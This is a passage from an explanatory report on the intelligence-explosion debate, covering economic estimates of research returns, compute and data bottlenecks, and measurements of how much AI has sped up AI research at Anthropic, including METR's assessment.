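The size of the error is hard to judge. A 22,000-fold gain is more than 14 doublings, while a 100-fold gain is fewer than seven, so an r based only on progress in small models would be less than half as large. But that correction is too severe for a leading company, which already has enormous computing power and would immediately get the full benefit of the next advance like the transformer. Also, the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so their results for large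 models are extrapolations.

### Other errors in the estimates

Counting papers could make the estimate of r too high or too low, because ideas move between fields. The transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, and a count of papers on language leaves that work out. If the neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the one counted, total effort also grew more slowly and the true r is higher than the estimate; if they grew faster, it is lower. For the estimate based on OpenAI, Ho and Whitfill think leaving out other research probably makes r too low, because staff and compute have likely grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies.

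Another problem is that the estimates mostly concern the efficiency of training, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently they run. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains part of this drop, but the drop still suggests that running efficiency may be improving faster than training efficiency, in which case r could be higher than the published figures. But r also depends on how much effort went into those improvements, which nobody has measured.

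Most estimates also leave out improvements developers make after a model's initial training, such as further training on specific tasks or better software for using tools. Counting these as progress would probably raise r.

*The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data instead of better algorithms. If people wrote or selected that data, extra AI researchers might not be able to produce the same gains. Ho and Whitfill say such a finding could make them think an explosion is less likely, but they add that AI can also check and filter data and generate new problems to learn from.

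The errors run in both directions, and nobody has a good estimate of their sizes, so we can't assume they cancel out. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%. That figure largely follows from their assumption that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, because about 60% of that range, measured in doublings, is above 1. Still, with evidence this weak, it would be hard to justify much more confidence in either direction.

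### A limit on working in parallel

Even an accurate estimate of r from past data might not predict how fast millions of AI researchers would make progress. In the standard growth equation, more researchers always mean faster progress. With a λ of 0.5, a million researchers make progress 32 times as fast as a thousand do, and a billion make it 1,000 times as fast as a thousand do. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. He gives the example of a factory that wants to produce robots more efficiently. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat.

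AI research has similar limits. Some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also need to avoid repeating one another's work and to combine what they learn. Trammell calls whatever helps with this "parallelization technology", such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment, this technology limits how much research effort can be useful. Better tools can raise that limit, but developing them also takes research.

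The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than the technology improves, the explosion still happens but takes longer. In Trammell's remaining case, the ceiling rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation might then speed up progress without making it keep accelerating.

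Trammell thinks there were usually too few researchers in the past to reach the ceiling, which would explain why it doesn't show up in historical data. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs. But an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one, and dates calculated from it are even less reliable. For example, the calculation in which progress becomes ten times faster after 17 months doesn't include the ceiling.

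AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this could raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. Copies of one model also tend to share biases, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, partly because AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous. Nobody has yet measured how fast the ceiling rises, so his argument is a better reason to distrust the forecasts than to expect slow progress.

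### The fishing pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a more general objection based on diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the first fish are easy to catch but those that remain are warier and live deeper. He cites the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, which fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He thinks AI researchers would have the same trouble, because running out of easy discoveries is "a feature of problems, not agents".

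Advocates can reply that the growth equation already includes the rising difficulty of new ideas, in the form of β, and that r is above 1 only if research gains outrun it. In the feedback loop, discoveries also add researchers, so the total number of discoveries can keep growing even as each one takes more work. Thorstad acknowledges that many advocates build diminishing returns into their models. He doesn't claim that diminishing returns make an explosion impossible, only that advocates need a strong argument that growth would overcome them.

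His better point is about how long the growth would last. He criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for inferring a long acceleration from one moment early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. The same criticism applies to estimates of r for AI, which rely on roughly a decade of data from a young field. Even if r was 1.5 over that decade, we can't infer what it will be after software becomes another million times more efficient. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, as software approaches physical limits, and say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

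In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its ceiling, and the starting value of r greatly affects how much software improves before progress stops accelerating. If r starts at 1.2, it stays above 1 for a sixth of the doublings on the way to the ceiling, compared with almost half if it starts at 1.9. With a ceiling ten billion times the starting efficiency, which is within their range, progress would keep accelerating until software was roughly 50 times more efficient in the first case and roughly 50,000 times more efficient in the second. Both starting values of r lie within Ho and Whitfill's range of central estimates.

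Chip research shows that high returns can last. The r of about 5 covers more than 21 doublings over four decades, as researchers kept pace with Moore's law. But Thorstad notes that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and that most of the others think it already has. A field can therefore have high returns for a long time and still run into physical limits.

How much the rising difficulty of new ideas matters depends on how large an intelligence explosion someone expects. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosopher's assessment of such criticism, likewise concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly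 improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI's abilities enough to affect safety within a short time. Several years of progress in one year would be such a change and would need far fewer doublings than the scenario Thorstad rejects.

### How to measure r

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. Their proposals include giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much each team improves its software, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They would also vary algorithms and training data separately to measure how much each contributes to AI progress.

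An experiment to settle the value of r would have to separate how much extra researchers help (λ) from how quickly improvements become harder to find (β), because historical data mix the two effects together. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. If every group had the same computing power and starting software, the differences in their progress would show λ. Keeping the groups at work for many rounds would then show β. The point at which additional agents mostly repeated one another's work would give an estimate of Trammell's ceiling.

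Such an experiment could be done now on a small model, but the answer might not hold for a large one, because the most valuable inventions that Gundlach and colleagues studied gave much smaller gains at small scale. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing ideas at the scale of the leading models takes as much computing power as training one, which very few organisations can afford. They doubt that experiments alone will resolve the question.

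AI companies could provide some of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of r require data on how companies divide research spending between human staff, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. They want governments to consider making companies report such data.

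## Could the speed-up happen without many more chips?

In a software feedback loop, a company's AI workforce might grow a thousandfold while its stock of chips barely changed. AI companies have always added researchers and chips together, so we can't directly infer from their record what happens when only the labour grows. Research also takes time, data and human effort on any task AI can't do, and any of these could slow it down.

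In practice the stock of chips will keep growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Writers assume a fixed stock to test whether software could cause an acceleration by itself.

### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can easily make up for less of the other, and complements if neither is much use without the other. Taxis and drivers are complements, because a firm with ten taxis gains almost nothing from its hundredth driver. Coal and gas are substitutes in a power station that can burn either.

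AI research needs labour, human or artificial, and compute for experiments. Labour can replace some compute, since better researchers choose more promising experiments, catch bugs before a run starts and end failing runs early. But labour cannot replace all compute, because machine learning is empirical and researchers still have to run experiments.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function, which assumes that σ is the same whatever the mix of inputs:

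F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is total research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and have equal weight, so F is also 1. Labour then grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98, so research effort doesn't quite double. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² = 30.25.

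| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. But σ values of 0.83 and 1 give fairly similar results until the workforce becomes enormous, so a large speed-up could still happen despite the ceiling.

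The r needed for the loop to keep accelerating also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 3 if compute has a weight of two-thirds. If σ is below 1, any acceleration ends as effort nears its ceiling, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* calls fairly implausible.

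### Evidence from four AI companies

Most estimates of σ come from other industries. For American manufacturing, the estimates are about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives equal weight to labour and compute, and calculates that with this value AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today on the same chips. Across the economic estimates the paper considers, the maximum ranges from 2 to 100 times today's speed.

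Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research they want to do, which let them estimate σ by comparing changes in relative prices with changes in compute per employee. For example, if wages double relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If the company doesn't change the mix, σ is zero.

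The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. The price of compute was the cost of renting the chips each company probably used, adjusted for chip quality.

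The weakest number was the estimate of research compute. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

They then estimated σ in two ways. The first counts the raw amount of research compute, and the second counts near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. If a company's research compute and the size of its training runs both grow tenfold, the input grows tenfold by the first measure but doesn't change by the second.

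The raw-compute version gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour could easily replace compute. The frontier version gave −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and assumptions:

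| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the raw-compute estimate in the last row is below 1, which implies that the inputs are complements rather than substitutes. One change in how they priced compute was enough to bring back a ceiling on the speed-up, though a high one.

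The two versions disagree because the price of a computation fell relative to wages while the price of an experiment rose. As computation became much cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But training runs grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests they had no good replacement.

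The raw-compute version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if that version were correct. This counts against the raw-compute version but doesn't establish that the other version is right.

The frontier version has its own serious problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot. The size of training runs also appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation's very close fit to the data is weak evidence for it.

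The one-third ratio is doubtful even for 2024. Epoch AI points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes "training" from "research" compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final training runs at about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, the last two being Chinese companies. A wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if the ratio had stayed constant at each company, but one figure per company isn't enough to tell whether it did.

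### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments as the largest models grow. If they can, more and better researchers can make much more progress with the same chips. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the chips soon limit how many experiments extra researchers can run.

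The size of experiments probably matters. The transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, so a small test would have greatly understated it. Other methods could help a small model but not a large one. And because new ideas get harder to find, researchers may need more experiments for each discovery, even after making each experiment as efficient as possible.

But developers already fit curves to the results of very small training runs to predict how a much larger model will perform. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions. In Whitfill and Wu's model, extrapolation removes the limit only if it keeps getting better. If a company can learn from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that number stays fixed unless AI researchers can learn from ever smaller fractions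 of a frontier run.

Forethought also argues from history. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithms kept improving. This is strong evidence against the extreme case in which σ is zero, but weaker evidence against a milder limit, because the number of researchers also grew and some of the measured progress came from the larger scale itself.

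Estimates of σ from manufacturing have other weaknesses as a guide to AI. Economists usually base them on data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of many thousands. The estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise to make better use of whatever is plentiful. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at a company became as good as its best researcher. The median guess was six times as fast.

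Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which means limited compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but could well stop the later ones. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could make AI training at least 100,000 times more efficient in under a year. This is a judgment based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. The researchers know the work well but have never had that much help.

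### Why efficiency may not remove the limit

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to experiment on models of a given ability, but this may not solve the problem. Suppose a company has enough research compute for 100 experiments, each a hundredth the size of its frontier training run. If it discovers a method that halves the compute needed to train a model to any given ability, it can run 200 experiments on models as good as the old ones.

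But the company will probably use the same method to train a better frontier model on the same chips. An experiment a hundredth the size of that training run takes as much computation as before, so the company can again run only 100 such experiments. Efficiency gains cancel out in this way in the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model.

A company could avoid this by not making its best model any better for a while. Each efficiency gain would then let it run more experiments and more copies of the same AI, and it could later use this larger workforce to develop a more capable model. Companies also don't always make the next training run bigger. OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT until GPT-5, which Epoch AI says used less than GPT-4.5. Delaying a better model would still only work if researchers could keep finding efficiency gains for a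 long time by experimenting on models of a fixed ability.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote, calls their estimates of σ inconclusive. It proposes an experiment like Ho and Whitfill's, but with randomly chosen amounts of labour as well as compute. The experiment would be expensive, though less so if AI agents supplied the labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice as much of both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, researchers and compute are complements.

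### Training runs that last months

Adding AI researchers doesn't by itself make a training run finish sooner. Epoch AI estimated that the final run for GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days. Eth and Davidson name training time as one of the two main obstacles to a software explosion, along with the fixed supply of compute. Training time also sets a minimum for the generation time, unless companies find another way to improve their models.

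More efficient training can shorten the wait for the next model, but the more of the gain a company uses for speed, the less it can use to make that model more capable. If its methods become four times as efficient, a run that took 120 days can produce an equally capable model in 30. To get a more capable model, the company has to train for longer than 30 days. It could, for example, do the equivalent of twice as much training as before in 60 days.

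The other way round the problem is to keep improving one model after its initial training, which takes much less time than training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues list both approaches but say it is unclear how far either can go.

### A shortage of data

AI progress has relied heavily on text from the internet and on examples of human experts at work. Research that Chan and colleagues cite suggests that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human examples may also be of little use for training AI that is better than any human.

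Researchers disagree about how much a data shortage would matter for software progress. Ho and colleagues (2024) argued that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same data. If so, software progress would itself ease the shortage. The shortage matters more if most software progress comes from better data. Even then, Cunningham and colleagues think AI might be able to produce more of the data used in later training, though better filtering of internet text seems to give only a one-time boost.

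AI systems already generate some of their own training data in mathematics and programming. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that worked. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can change training code and measure whether the result improves. But in biology, feedback may have to come from slow and costly laboratory work. A shortage of data might therefore leave AI improving quickly at AI research but not at much else.

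Even in AI research, getting around the data problem this way requires chips, because testing a training method means training a model. If large experiments are the scarce input, data about which methods work at scale will be scarce too.

### The tasks AI cannot do

Suppose AI could do 90% of the work in a research project instantly, but people still had to do the other 10% at their usual speed. A project that took 100 days would take 10, so AI could speed it up at most tenfold. If AI did its share only ten times as fast as people, the project would take 9 + 10 = 19 days, a speed-up of about five.

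Karnofsky thought this was the weakest point of his case for a decisive century. In a 2021 post, *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, he asked what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of what scientific progress requires. AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or be able to run them but unable to get permission from regulators. People might not trust AI with some tasks it could do. Even AI that did everything a scientist does might have to wait for results from the physical world.

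He accepted that the objection was "about right as stated", and that only a small and limited set of tasks could be left to humans without slowing things down a lot. He also conceded that he had not explained how such extreme automation could happen. But he replied that automation need not cover the whole economy. Automating the development of computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough to produce explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power.

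The newer argument requires automating fewer kinds of work, since software research needs no mines, factories or rockets. Full automation is therefore easier to imagine than it was for Karnofsky's list, but by the same arithmetic, a few tasks that need human judgment could still limit the overall speed.

The tenfold cap applies when research needs every task in fixed proportions. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives a more general formula. If only people can do a share h of the tasks, research effort can reach at most (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) times what people would achieve alone. Here σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, for example how easily running many extra automated tests makes up for spending less time thinking about which test to run. The formula assumes that people can move freely to the tasks only they can do.

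| Share only people can do | Cap if σ is 0 | Cap if σ is 0.5 | Cap if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | about 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | about 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times | about 130,000 times |

Tadepalli uses 0.61 as a central value, borrowed from an economic model of automation, but considers a range from 0 to 0.83. Depending on where in that range the true value lies, the same 10% of human work could be a severe limit or hardly matter.

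Davidson had also pointed out in 2023 that the cap rises when AI takes over more tasks, so progress could keep accelerating even if AI never automated everything. To estimate how fast this might happen, Tadepalli used measurements from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and the length of task that AI can complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If longer tasks are harder for AI and their lengths follow the pattern in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. A human share of 10% would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two, and the strictest cap would rise from 10 to 25 and then to 62.

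Tadepalli attributes 46% of that trend to software, so only part of it would continue on a fixed stock of chips. In 85% of simulations with different inputs, the human share still shrank fast enough to support a self-sustaining acceleration. The condition on AI efficiency failed more often, and both conditions held in only 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

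The estimate assumes that an AI that can do one eight-hour task can do every shorter task. Real research may contain short tasks that AI finds very hard, such as deciding which of two odd results is worth pursuing. METR's 96 tasks can also all be timed and scored, so they may leave out the kind of work that humans will keep doing longest.

AI may also help much more with some parts of software than with others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause temporary "growth spurts". For instance, if the code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's capacity, better engineering could at most double its efficiency. Once it reached that limit, progress would depend on the parts where AI helps less, such as new model designs, which are harder to test.

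In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. But several moderate limits can add up to a large one, and models of one limit usually leave out the others. Tadepalli's model, for example, includes the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for their experiments. It therefore addresses Karnofsky's worry about the last 1% of tasks, but not his worry about waiting for results.

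## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

By 2026 the leading AI companies were using their own models for much of their research, so people could start to measure the feedback loop as well as forecast it. The published figures describe three different things: the share of the work that AI does, such as the percentage of new code it writes; the rise in each researcher's output; and the pace of AI progress, meaning how quickly the models improve. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the pace of progress, which can change very little even when AI does most of the work.

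Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI takes over all of it. They now have twice as much time for everything else, so if every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, each researcher's output doubles. But if software progress depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, doubling the labour with the same chips speeds up software progress by only 41%. If half of AI progress comes from software and the rest from bigger training runs, AI progress as a whole speeds up by about 20%, so a year's worth of progress takes about ten months.

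### Inside Anthropic

Many of the public figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. As of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code. By another of the company's measures, Claude did 1% of research work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. That measure is more relevant to the argument, because a researcher who writes no code may still decide every step.

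The typical engineer at Anthropic was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thought was somewhat too high.

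There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In early 2025 METR ran an experiment in which programmers could use AI on some tasks but not others. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with them, but the experiment shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

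*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls a true fourfold gain very unlikely. Such a gain would require AI to be as useful as letting every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings as well as coding.

Tests with a fixed goal don't rely on self-assessment. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another project, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could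 do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

There is much less evidence about how well AI chooses what to research. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, we can't conclude that Claude has better judgment than they do, but the improvement between models is more informative.

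Some evidence from outside the companies comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. By April 2026, contestants had credited AI agents in four recent entries, according to METR (2026). Some methods from the contest have been used in much larger models, so its results can matter for real AI development. But an agent's winning idea may have come from published work in its training data.

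### From eight times the code to less than twice the pace

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much eight times as much code might speed up research. Other people at METR disagreed with his assumptions, but his calculation illustrates how a large increase in code can lead to a much smaller increase in the pace of research.

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps them only with coding. The simplest economic model sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, between coding and other work at 1. In that model, each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Surprisingly, other values of σ give nearly the same answer.

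| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less of their day coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free up a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers code nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same eightfold rise.

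Kwa then used an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a 2.83-fold rise in labour makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold rise.

Much of the eightfold increase in code may also be padding. In METR's experiment, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, although this estimate is very uncertain. Dividing by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much code. With that figure, a more detailed version of Kwa's model, in which AI helps less with the most important code, gives a 1.8- to 2.1-fold increase in each researcher's output. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research only 40–50% faster.

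Researchers may also be writing code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for displaying a project's task list. But AI probably helps with more than coding. If it made all other work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's simplest estimate of researcher output would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. His central estimate for coding agents alone was about 2.5.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

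Kwa started from one published number. METR staff later got a much closer look at the company and published the results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

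METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It compared how quickly the company's scores had risen before and after October 2025. Its main estimate was that they had since risen 1.9 times as fast, which means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analysed the data:

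| METR's estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes every developer's models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less well tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

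The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks, with answers that someone can check. Progress on these tasks could double without progress on choosing research questions also doubling. Good tests are also getting scarcer, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. AI ability has no natural scale, so a doubling on this index need not be a doubling on another.

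METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. Taken literally, 80% of an increase of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the lower estimate of 1.4 times, the same share would give about 1.3 times.

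Readers cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR, which had the right to disclose the redactions, wrote that they covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw all of it might still disagree.

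METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This bears directly on the disputes about compute and the tasks AI can't do, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that their expectations biased the findings, but it doesn't make up for the redacted evidence.

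### What doubling the pace would require

Anthropic's own estimates had been slightly lower. In April 2026 it said that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a private version of the August report, in which the company thought it "plausible" that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

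The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the fastest sustained rate at which its models improved before AI contributed much. The company meets the threshold if its models reach that rate, or it expects them to, and AI plausibly caused the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

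Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. The threshold is a useful rule for a company, but the feedback loop does not change abruptly when the acceleration factor reaches 2.

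Cotra also worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from bigger training runs, so if they are growing no faster than before, software has to make up the whole difference. Software must improve three times as fast as before if it used to supply half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to supply two-thirds. Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for some uncertainty.

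If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that two- to threefold speed-up, or between four and nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep the same pace. Cotra roughly guesses that AI now has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to keep that pace. Staff at the company informally report a gain of about twelve times.

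The two numbers agree well, but neither is strong evidence. Cotra's depends on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally, and the staff's is another self-assessment. Cotra's ten is also much higher than Kwa's 2.5. Kwa counted only help with coding, so help with other work probably explains part of the gap. His data also ended in the second quarter, but a fourfold rise in the total in a few months would be surprising. AI may also have caused less of the speed-up than METR guessed, or research may depend more on labour than Cotra assumed.

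### The same jump, a year later?

Another possible cause of the speed-up is the arrival of reasoning models, which learn through trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. Two straight lines described those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

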